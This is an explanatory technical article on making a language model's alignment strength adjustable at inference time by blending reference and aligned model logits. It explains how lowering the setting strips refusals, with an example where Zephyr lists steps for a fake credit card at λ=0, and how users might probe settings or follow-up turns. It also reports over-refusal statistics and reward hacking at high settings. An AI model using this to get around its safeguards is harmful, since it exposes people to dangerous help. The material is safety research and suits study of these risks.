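# Safety when alignment strength can be adjusted at inference time

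## What does it mean to make alignment strength adjustable at inference time?

A language model first learns to predict text. In later training stages, called alignment, it learns to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer and refuse requests that could cause harm. The result normally stays fixed once the developer releases the model. With inference-time adjustment, someone can weaken or strengthen the effect of alignment training by setting a number during inference, when the trained model is generating text. The setting can differ between users or requests.

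*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a request for help in making a fake credit card. It compares replies from Zephyr-7b, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, at four values of a strength setting called λ. At 0, the reply is a numbered set of instructions. At 1/6, it opens with a statement against crime but still gives a general overview. At 1, which reproduces the released model, the reply is a plain warning about legal and financial consequences. At 10, the warning is more emphatic, but words run together and the text starts to lose coherence.

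Setting λ to 0 removes only the effect of Zephyr's preference training. The model has still been trained on example conversations, so it is more than a raw text predictor, which is probably why its reply at 0 is so orderly. The example uses one request and prints one reply per setting, so it shows that compliance, hedging, refusal and breakdown can all occur at different values of λ, but not how often each occurs.

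### How a refusal comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, from the text so far. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

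Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and has a logit of 3, and one that starts an answer and has a logit of 1. The refusal then has a probability of 88%. Raising the answer's logit by two makes both equally likely, and raising it by another two reduces the refusal's probability to 12%. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a shift of this size at the start can determine the whole reply.

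A base model has been trained only to predict text. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) says developers then train it on some combination of instructions and preferences. The result is an aligned model, which handles ordinary tasks and refuses requests that its developer's policies forbid. Refusals are generated from token scores, like all the model's other output, so anything that changes those scores can also change the refusals.

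Preference training rewards a model for preferred answers and penalises it for drifting away from the reference model, the model it started from. A coefficient, β, sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the model so close to the reference that alignment achieves little, while a small β can let it drift into reward hacking, where it scores well on the training reward but its writing gets worse. Liu and colleagues' λ approximates changing β after training, because blending the scores of the reference and aligned models at setting λ approximates a model trained with a penalty weight of β/λ. Zephyr was trained with a β of 0.1, so setting λ to 10 imitates a penalty weight of 0.01. A penalty that weak does little to keep the model near the reference, which fits the garbled text in the example.

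### Two error rates

A model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both for 21 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They counted a harmful request as a failure only when a second model, acting as judge, found the content of the answer unsafe. Five of the models scored as follows on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless requests that look risky:

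| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across all 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance rates have almost no correlation (r = −0.03). Airavata-7B refuses two in five harmless requests and still produces unsafe content for more than one in ten harmful ones, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. The harmful compliance figures are less reliable than the over-refusal figures, because two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were unsafe.

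These comparisons are between different models, whereas a strength setting changes the behavior of a single model. Anthropic's tests of its Claude models are more relevant because they compare the same model under two conditions. The company tested Claude Opus 5 through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and on its consumer site, where such instructions apply. The model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of harmful prompts on the API and 98.54% on the site. Its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts it refused, was also higher on the site, at 0.47% against 0.09%. Both rates were higher on the site for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 too. A system prompt is text and not a strength setting, and the over-refusal rates are tiny, but within each model, more caution about harmful requests came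 with more refusals of harmless ones. A strength setting may well have the same effect.

### Where a setting can act, and who might hold it

Researchers have placed the adjustment at five points:

- Output scores: the software runs the reference model and the aligned model side by side and blends their logits at every token, as in the Zephyr example, which doubles memory use and decoding time.
- Guidance term: the software compares one model's predictions with and without a given prompt and multiplies the difference by a number, the guidance scale.
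- Weights: someone averages the parameters of the two models in a chosen proportion and runs the single model that results.
- Activations: activation steering adds a fixed vector, times a chosen strength, to the model's internal activations during generation.
- A component trained for the purpose: Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, insert one extra layer near the input, train only that layer on preferences, and use λ to mix the outputs computed with and without it.

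With two models, a λ between 0 and 1 interpolates between them. A λ above 1 extrapolates beyond the aligned model, and a negative λ pushes the output away from it, which reverses the training. Outside safety, engineers have long used controlled text generation to give output a certain style. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) explains that a parameter usually determines how far to shift the output probabilities there too.

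In practice, companies often adjust a filter around the model. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), for example, a separate defender assesses each query, blocks the clearly dangerous ones and attaches safety information to the rest before the protected model sees them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This arrangement varies the protection by customer without using a strength setting.

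The provider, meaning the company that trains and hosts the model, could keep control of alignment strength to itself. It could also give control to a vetted deployer, a business that builds a product on the model and has passed some check, or to any API user. Zhu and colleagues ask whether λ could become a user control "similar to a temperature parameter". Temperature governs how random the choice of tokens is, and many APIs already let callers set it.

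Finally, anyone who has the weights can control the setting. Liu and colleagues point out that the publishers of Llama-2 and Mistral 7B released both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and that such pairs can serve as the reference and aligned models. Anyone who downloads a pair can adjust alignment strength themselves, and no provider can limit the range.

### The case for a setting

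Over-refusal can hinder legitimate research. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 requests for help with protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some refusals were surely right, since a third of the requests concerned toxins or tightly controlled pathogens, but another third concerned ordinary human proteins. A refusal in the middle of an automated research pipeline also stops the pipeline, rather than just lowering the quality of the result. Weidener and colleagues work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write as people who have encountered such refusals in their own work.

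Providers know about the problem and sometimes accept it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology filter because the alternative was to delay the model's general release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% by August 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that another new filter also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. On this argument, a setting that customers could turn down would spare legitimate users the wait for a better filter.

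People also need different things from a model. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of video game developers, who write violent dialogue, and managers of harassment training, who have to recognise various forms of discriminatory language. It also cites cultural differences, such as alcohol being legal for adults in most Western countries but prohibited in many other countries. Retraining a model for each group would cost too much.

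These are good reasons to make behaviour adjustable, but weaker reasons to control it with a single strength number. The publisher in an Islamic country wants the model to be stricter about one subject. The game studio in the same paper wants fight scenes with blood but no severed limbs. Neither request amounts to "more" or "less" alignment, so Zhang and colleagues train the model to follow written descriptions of what to allow.

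Of the reasons to make alignment strength adjustable, reducing the compute needed for tuning best suits a numerical setting. A developer looking for the right β would ordinarily train a new model for each candidate value. Liu and colleagues instead varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, which let them examine eleven versions of Zephyr-7b using two existing sets of weights. The developer can then retrain only at the most promising value. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same saving, since steering a frozen model avoids repeated updates to its weights. A developer gets the full benefit even if customers never see the setting.

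### The worry

Turning the alignment strength down removes refusals regardless of who is asking. The fake credit card instructions came from a setting inside the ordinary range, and any range that reaches 0 includes the reference model, which is the model before its preference training. If the reference model readily helps with crimes, then offering the whole range means offering that model too.

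Testing also gets harder. A provider can measure each configuration it ships, as Anthropic did with its two, but a continuous setting has too many values to test them all. Good results at λ = 1 are by themselves weak evidence about λ = 0.6. Raising λ doesn't necessarily improve safety either, given what happened to the text at λ = 10.

Adjusting a single number can also change more than the user intends. Someone who lowers λ to get a less stilted style may also reduce refusals without noticing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* makes a related criticism, that existing inference-time methods typically optimise one score and so either leave out safety constraints or include them as penalties that someone has to tune by hand.

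Researchers who want adjustable models disagree about who should control the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues would let only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, write the description of allowed content. The provider would review it, and end users would not have direct access to the controllable model. Zhu and colleagues would like users to set the strength themselves. Their experiments, on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, tested instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness but did not measure refusals, so the results do not show whether giving users this control would be safe.

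Over-refusal may not call for an adjustable setting at all. The released Qwen-2.5-7B kept both error rates under 1% on OR-Bench, so better training can apparently reduce needless refusals without losing the justified ones. However, withholding a setting achieves little where both sets of weights are public, because the people who would misuse it already have what they need to build it. Others can at least learn what to expect from careful measurement.

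### Gradual, sudden and adversarial loss

How serious the worry is depends on how safety fails as the setting λ changes. H(λ) denotes the harmful compliance rate at λ.

When safety declines gradually, small changes in λ cause small changes in H. If H rose linearly from 2% at λ = 1 to 42% at λ = 0, each 0.1 decrease in λ would raise H by four percentage points. An operator could watch the rate climb and decide where to stop.

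If the loss is sudden, H stays low over most of the range and then jumps within a narrow band around a threshold. Tests at 1.0 and 0.8 might then give similar results even if H is much higher at 0.7. A provider would have to find the threshold, keep a margin from it, and find out whether it is the same for other models and other kinds of request.

Both definitions concern a rate over many requests. If the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the reply to a single request can flip from a refusal to an answer at an exact value of λ. When different requests flip at different values, the average still rises smoothly. A threshold in H means that many requests flip at nearly the same value of λ.

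In an adversarial loss, typical behaviour looks acceptable, but a user can choose a setting that fails. The average of H over commonly used settings may be low while its maximum over the permitted range is high, and someone who wants harmful output will look for the maximum. Trying several settings increases the risk further. If ten permitted settings each failed on a different 2% of harmful requests, H would never exceed 2%, but a person who tried all ten would get answers to 20% of those requests. An adversarial loss can occur just as easily with a gradual curve as with a sudden one, because a user who is allowed to set λ to 0 can do so directly.

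## Why does mixing two models' outputs act as a strength setting?

Preference training pulls a model in two directions, towards replies that people like and back towards the reference model. Liu and colleagues proved that a developer who has trained one aligned model this way can calculate what any other balance between the two would have produced. The result is exact for whole replies but approximate when applied one token at a time, which is how language models write.

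### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Let ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a complete reply y, and let r(y) be the reward, a score for how much people would like that reply. Training looks for a new distribution p over replies that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ p(y)·r(y) − β·KL(p ‖ ref)

The sum runs over all possible replies, so the first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty for drifting. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from ref:

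KL(p ‖ ref) = Σ p(y)·log[p(y) / ref(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible p turns out to have a simple form:

aligned(y) = ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises or lowers each reply's reference probability according to its reward. If one reply's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 148 when β is 0.1, but only by about 1.6 when β is 1.

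Liu and colleagues cite earlier work for this formula. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a proof that takes only a few lines. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β·log[Z·aligned(y)/ref(y)], and substituting that into the objective turns it into

β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ aligned)

The first term does not depend on p. The divergence in the second term is smallest, at zero, when p equals the aligned distribution, so this p is optimal. The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains.

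### One trained model gives all the others

Now suppose the developer had used a penalty weight of β/λ. The exponent r(y)/β becomes λ·r(y)/β, so the new model's probabilities are proportional to ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)^λ. Working this out seems to require the reward, but the earlier formula already gives exp(r(y)/β) as Z·aligned(y)/ref(y). After substitution, the factor Z^λ is the same for every reply and drops out:

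mixed(y) ∝ ref(y)·[aligned(y) / ref(y)]^λ = ref(y)^(1−λ) · aligned(y)^λ

The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". The formula is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities, whereas an ordinary average would add weighted probabilities. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. Setting it to 0.5 gives the model that training with twice the penalty would have produced.

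When λ is between 0 and 1, a geometric mixture keeps a reply unlikely if either model gives it almost no probability. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mixture minimizes the weighted sum of its divergences from the two models, with weight 1−λ on the reference model and λ on the aligned model. In that sense, it is the best compromise between them. When λ is outside this range, one weight is negative and the mixture is no longer a compromise.

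### Generating a reply

Nobody can add up probabilities over every possible reply, so Liu and colleagues apply the same mixing to each next token instead. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant. Multiplying powers of probabilities therefore amounts to taking a weighted sum of logits, and the rule becomes

next-token probabilities = softmax[λ·aligned logits + (1−λ)·reference logits]

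Another way to write the blended logits is reference + λ·(aligned − reference). The bracket holds whatever alignment training changed at this point in the text, and λ scales that change. (A guidance scale multiplies a difference in the same way.) The software then runs a short loop:

1. Both models read the prompt and the reply so far, and each computes a logit for every possible next token.
2. The software blends the two sets of logits using λ.
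3. It applies softmax and draws a token.
4. It adds that token to the text that both models read, and starts again unless the token marks the end of the reply.

Both models receive the same text, including tokens that one of them would rarely have generated. The loop also works if λ changes from one token to the next.

To mix two models' outputs, the models must divide text into the same tokens, and the software needs each model's full set of next-token probabilities. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes these requirements for a closely related method.

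Running two models doubles the memory and computation needed, so Liu and colleagues saved memory by storing both Zephyr models at reduced precision, four bits per weight. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) offers two less demanding methods. The first mixes the outputs of a single model with and without an extra trained layer. This avoids storing a second model, but it slows generation and doubles the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for text already processed. The second trains the reference model to imitate the mixture at one chosen λ. The trained model needs no extra memory or computation to run, but its setting is fixed.

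### What is lost by normalising at every token

The exact mixture uses one normalising constant for all replies, while the token rule computes a new one at each step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two procedures for a simpler task, making a single model favour its most likely replies more strongly. The two procedures agree only if the product of the constants from each step is the same for every reply, which it generally isn't.

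The same argument applies to two models. For λ between 0 and 1, the token rule divides by a constant at each step, which is 1 where the models agree about the next token and shrinks towards 0 as they disagree more. The rule therefore gives extra probability to replies that pass through points of disagreement.

A hypothetical example shows why this could matter for safety. Suppose both models begin their reply to a harmful request with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" half the time, and agree on everything that follows "Sorry". After "Sure", the reference model gives instructions 99% of the time and a warning 1% of the time, while the aligned model does the reverse. At λ = 0.5, the token rule still begins with "Sure" half the time and gives instructions in half of those replies, so 25% of all replies contain instructions. In the exact mixture, about 8% do, because no continuation of "Sure"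 is likely under both models. If the models disagreed after "Sorry" instead, the token rule would produce more refusals than the exact mixture.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for a single model. The exact method assigns a 21% probability to replies that open with a token whose continuations are all uncertain, while the token-by-token method assigns them 31%.

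Chan and colleagues measured the mismatch in GPT-2, a small early language model. They combined its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions. The token-by-token method gave too much probability to generic completions such as "a great guy" relative to "Carl Sagan". They then prompted the model for someone who was both a physicist and an author. Scores for whole completions correlated almost perfectly with the model's probabilities under that prompt (0.96), while token-by-token scores barely correlated with them (0.09).

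The error is probably smaller when the two models are a reference model and an aligned model trained from it, because they are much more alike than those two prompts. When Liu and colleagues tested T5 models on summarisation, mixtures performed much like models retrained at the corresponding penalty, although the gap widened on one measure above λ = 1.

### One reward or several stages

The proof also assumes that the aligned model is the optimum for one reward and one β, with the penalty measured from the same reference model used in the mixture. Few released models fit this description closely. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a typical sequence of supervised fine-tuning on example replies, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the penalty in the last stage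 keeps the model close to its state just after supervised fine-tuning, which already differs from the base model. The reinforcement learning objective in *Select and Improve* (2026), which presents its setup as standard, has no penalty, so there is no β to divide by λ.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer. Any aligned model is the exact optimum for the reward β·log[aligned(y)/ref(y)], which can be checked by substituting this expression into the closed-form solution. Mixing two models therefore always corresponds to scaling some reward. But this reward covers everything that training changed, including mistakes and side effects, so it may differ from anything the developer meant to reward.

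So the meaning of λ depends on the pair of models. Zephyr comes close to meeting the assumptions because its developers trained the aligned model from the reference model in a single stage of DPO with a known β. It is therefore reasonable to read λ = 0.5 as "trained with about twice the penalty". The difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 includes learning to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so lowering λ weakens those abilities along with the refusals.

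### What the rule predicts for refusals

The token rule predicts how a refusal gives way as λ changes. The log-odds of refusing are the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering, so log-odds of 0 mean that the two are equally likely. When logits are blended, the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with λ.

The following numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from an experiment. A model can begin its reply to a certain harmful request with either a refusal or an answer. The log-odds of refusing are −3 in the reference model and +5 in the aligned model. At setting λ they are

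(1−λ)·(−3) + λ·5 = −3 + 8λ

They cross zero at λ = 0.375. The last column of the table gives the average chance of refusal across this request and two others, with thresholds of 0.125 and 0.625.

| λ | Log-odds of refusing | Chance of refusing | If the software always takes the likeliest token | Average over three requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | answers | 11% |
| 0.25 | −1 | 27% | answers | 35% |
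| 0.375 | 0 | 50% | tie | 50% |
| 0.5 | +1 | 73% | refuses | 65% |
| 0.75 | +3 | 95% | refuses | 89% |
| 1 | +5 | 99% | refuses | 98% |

For a single request, the chance of refusing follows an S-shaped curve as λ changes. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.9 reduces it by less than one percentage point, while lowering λ from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces it by about 20 points. Someone who tests only near λ = 1 and counts refusals will see almost no change. The log-odds of refusing fall by 0.8 in both cases, so a tester who can read the logits would notice the decline long before refusals begin to fail.

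A similar pattern appears during training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how a small update changes a model's tendency to produce an aligned reply. The effect is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the current probability of such a reply, so an update has the largest effect, in either direction, when p is near 50%.

The curve also gets steeper the more training changed the log-odds. In the example, training raises them by 8, and the chance of refusing falls from 90% to 10% as λ decreases by about 0.55. If training had moved them from −15 to +25, the threshold would still be 0.375, but the same fall would happen over a decrease of 0.11. The aligned model would look safer at λ = 1, but its refusal rate would drop more abruptly as λ was lowered. λ = 0.5 for one pair of models is therefore not comparable to λ = 0.5 for another. Reichherzer and colleagues make the same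 point about their own strength setting, which represents a different shift in the logits for each fine-tuned model.

Near λ = 1, blending logits keeps the chance of refusing higher than averaging probabilities would. Averaging would lower it in a straight line from 99% at λ = 1 to 5% at λ = 0. At λ = 0.9, the chance of refusing would be about 90% with averaging, compared with about 98% with blended logits.

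When the software always takes the most likely token, the S-curve becomes a step at λ = 0.375. Averaging over requests makes the curve more gradual. Between λ = 0.5 and 0.25, the single request falls 46 percentage points, but the average of three falls only 30 because the three requests cross their thresholds at different values of λ. The algebra does not determine how far apart the thresholds are in a real test set.

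A real reply also involves more than a choice between two tokens, since a model can refuse in many ways or begin an answer and then change course. Reichherzer and colleagues note that even if the log-odds for tokens follow a straight line, those for whole replies need not. Their running example is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. They measured how often it wrote an insecure comparison as they moved the setting away from the fine-tuned model. The logarithm of the failure rate rose in a nearly straight line over part of the range, then levelled off once failures became common. An S-curve also rises this way on a logarithmic scale, because the log-odds of a rare event nearly equal the logarithm of its probability.

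Zhu and colleagues found a similar result in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which they trained to switch between long and short reasoning. Reasoning length changed most around λ = 0.5. Both results fit an S-curve, but neither involves refusals of harmful requests.

### Settings above 1 and below 0

The derivation doesn't require λ to stay below 1. A λ of 2 corresponds to half the original penalty. Weakening the penalty can help if the developer made it too strong, but it also makes reward hacking more likely. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this risk with T5-small, a small text model, by rewarding summaries only for having the right length. Raising λ increased the reward but made the summaries worse.

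At high settings, the token rule can also favor tokens that both models rate as unlikely. The blended logits equal the aligned logits plus (λ−1) times the difference between the two models' logits, so at large λ the difference dominates. For example, suppose a sensible token has a logit of 5 in the aligned model and 4.5 in the reference model, while an odd token has logits of 0 and −2. At λ = 1, the sensible token is about 148 times more likely. But training raised the odd token's logit by 2 and the sensible token's by only 0.5, so the odd token overtakes it at about λ = 4.3 and is thousands of times more likely at λ = 10. This effect probably explains much of the garbled text that Zephyr produced at λ = 10.

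*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that retraining with a very small penalty tends to make a model collapse onto a few outputs that earn the reward if it cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of mixture to Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, and found it most stable with λ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the images looked worse and showed signs of reward hacking, and the method can even produce an invalid probability distribution. With text, softmax always returns valid probabilities, so the software keeps generating at any setting, however poor the output.

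A higher λ can also increase over-refusal. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a harmless request are −7 in the reference model and −3 in the aligned model, which refuses it about 5% of the time. Training made this refusal only slightly more common, but setting λ = 2 doubles the change in log-odds, which raises them to +1 and the refusal rate to 73%.

Extrapolation strengthens unwanted effects of training in the same way. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* uses extrapolation to find these effects. In one test, Goodfire's researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the trained model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. At a setting equivalent to λ = 1.3, it did so about once in 30. Turning up alignment strength therefore makes a model safer only to the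 extent that the training made it safer.

A negative λ reverses the reward, so the mixture favours behaviour that training discouraged. In Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models, this just meant thinking for longer.

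## How do safety and quality change as the two models' outputs are mixed?

Researchers have measured how λ affects the quality of a model's answers much more thoroughly than how it affects safety. None of the papers described here plots harmful compliance at closely spaced values of λ for a reference model and its aligned version. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 test that blended a helpful model with a harmless one, and from two 2026 methods that mix in a safe model to supply refusals that another model lacks.

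### Quality at different settings

Liu and colleagues published the basic experiments in 2024, on models that are now old. In one, they trained the text model T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts, with a β of 0.1. They then mixed its outputs with those of its reference model at six settings from λ = 0.5 to λ = 10, and generated summaries of 1,000 posts at each. A larger model, PaLM 2, compared the summaries in pairs and picked the better one. The mixtures did about as well as retrained models, and some with λ above 1 beat the aligned model itself, which suggests that the original penalty was too strong.

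They repeated the experiment with a model aligned by DPO, and this time the better values of λ were below 1. The task and the penalty weight (β = 0.1) were the same in both cases, so the best value of λ depended on the training algorithm.

Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 for Zephyr-7b and evaluated it on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions in eight subject areas, with GPT-4 scoring each answer from 1 to 10. The score peaked near λ = 1 and was still close to its peak at 0.5. They then retrained Zephyr at the penalty that corresponds to 0.5. The new model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the reference model's ability in school mathematics. Based on these results, a developer could reasonably release the λ = 0.5 version. But MT-Bench does not test refusals, so it does not measure whether that version answers harmful requests more often.

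Low settings can bring back other faults too. Liu and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding claims. Given two arguments about student loan debt, the mixture at λ = 0.011 added that the debt hits low-income borrowers hardest, which neither argument mentioned. At λ = 2 it kept to the two arguments, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. This is a single example without an error rate, but the best of the printed outputs came at λ = 2, whereas Zephyr scored highest near λ = 1.

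The paper's only evidence about harmful requests is the fake credit card example, which is too little to show where refusals usually give way.

### One model with a built-in setting

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues tested their extra layer at five settings on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each base model on example conversations, which gave the model at λ = 0. They then trained the layer with DPO on preference data meant to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

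| Test | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (how often a judge model prefers its answers) | 8.3% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| MT-Bench, first question | 7.43 | 8.17 | 8.21 | 8.48 | 8.51 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 7.01 | 7.53 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 56.4% | 57.3% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |

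Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would choose a λ of 1.5 or 2, where mathematics scores are 13 to 17 points lower than at λ = 0. The pattern also varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B did best at mathematics at λ = 1, with 60.7%, and did worse at both 0 and 2.

Scores on follow-up questions probably fell because the preference data contained only single exchanges. In one example, the model solved a logic puzzle about executives' parked cars. When the user then asked for the car colours in order, it ignored the puzzle and listed colours by their general popularity. More training on longer conversations beforehand mostly removed the decline.

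Zhu and colleagues also found that they could avoid it by lowering λ during the conversation. With λ = 2 for the first question and 0.3 for the follow-up, the follow-up score was 7.71, compared with 5.58 when λ stayed at 2. A product that did this would answer follow-up questions with most of the preference training switched off. Someone who wanted harmful output might then ask for it in the second message, but the experiment did not test this.

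*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, also by Zhu and colleagues, reprints these dialogue results and adds figures for Liu and colleagues' two-model mixture at λ = 2. Compared with ordinary DPO training, the mixture raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. It lowered the score from 15.6% to 9.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the four models. Going beyond the aligned model can therefore raise the score of one model and lower that of another from the same family.

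The most abrupt change in either paper occurs in the two models trained to switch between long and short reasoning, where a higher λ means less reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested them on problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average reply was 10,576 tokens at λ = 0, 9,942 at 0.25 and 8,718 at 0.5. At 0.75 the average was only 712 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 43% to 11%. Raising λ to 1 barely changed either figure.

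The start of a model's reply determines whether it works through a problem or answers at once, much as it determines whether the model refuses. This result is therefore the best sign so far that mixing outputs can produce a threshold in average behaviour. It may overstate the risk of a threshold in refusals, because competition problems resemble one another and could easily all switch at about the same setting, while harmful requests are more varied. The settings tested were also 0.25 apart, too far to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual change.

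High settings do not always ruin the text. In *Flexible Realignment*, Zhu and colleagues also trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each to imitate the mixture at one fixed λ. The reference model solved 30% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the copies solved 38% at λ = 0.5 and 41% at λ = 1.5. At λ = 10 they solved about 30%, using roughly half as many tokens as the reference. Brief training may have moved the copies only partway towards the extreme mixture, which would explain why they kept working at settings where Zephyr began to run words together.

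Neither paper reports how often the model complies with harmful requests. TruthfulQA comes closest to a safety test, but it measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and a model that does well on it can still help with a crime.

### A helpful model mixed with a harmless one

Mitchell and colleagues showed in 2023 that the effect of alignment training can be moved from one model to another. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, measures what training changed in a small model and adds that change to a large base model:

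large base + (small aligned − small base)

Each term is the log probability a model gives to a possible next token. One combination added the difference between the aligned and base versions of Llama-2 7B to the base version of Llama-2 70B. In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small aligned model favors a place as the answer but can't identify the city, while the large base model contains the right facts but does not reliably follow the question. Combining them produces the right city. Across three model families, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large aligned model has over a small one.

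As with a high λ, the added difference can boost unlikely tokens too much. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the boost for tokens outside the small aligned model's most likely choices. The mildest version of this filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but the two stricter versions increased them to about 0.35.

They also tested safety by training two copies of Llama-2-7B with DPO, one purely for helpfulness and the other purely for harmlessness, and varying the weight between them. GPT-4 judged the replies to a set of dialogue prompts. As the weight moved from one model to the other, helpfulness and the share of harmful replies changed together smoothly. Applying the same changes to the 70B base model gave more helpfulness for the same amount of harm.

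The weight in this test is not the strength setting λ. Let w be the weight on the helpful model. The blended logits are then

base + w·(helpful − base) + (1−w)·(harmless − base) = w·helpful + (1−w)·harmless

The 7B base model cancels out, so every setting blends two fully trained models and no setting weakens the training as a whole. The smooth curve suggests that mixing outputs does not always create a threshold, but it is weak evidence about what happens as λ falls towards a base model with no alignment. The prompts came from a collection that includes many everyday questions, so the share of harmful replies does not measure how often the model complies with harmful requests.

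### Restoring refusals with a safe model

Further training on medical or financial text can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, tried to restore refusals by mixing in a small, safe model called the anchor. Their anchor was always Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Most of the models it had to protect divide text into different tokens, so ordinary mixing of logits would not work. ALIGNBEAM gets round this in four steps:

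1. The software takes the anchor's 50 most likely next tokens, converts them to text and looks up the same text in the other model's vocabulary. It normally drops any token that has no single match.
2. For each token that remains, it averages the two models' probabilities, with a weight of α on the anchor.
3. It keeps the three likeliest tokens as possible openings and extends each one by the same averaging, usually until it is six tokens long.
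4. The unprotected model finishes all three replies alone. A judge model scores them for harm, and the software returns the safest.

Chawla and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 687 harmful requests. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". They used a separate judge model to classify each reply as harmful or not.

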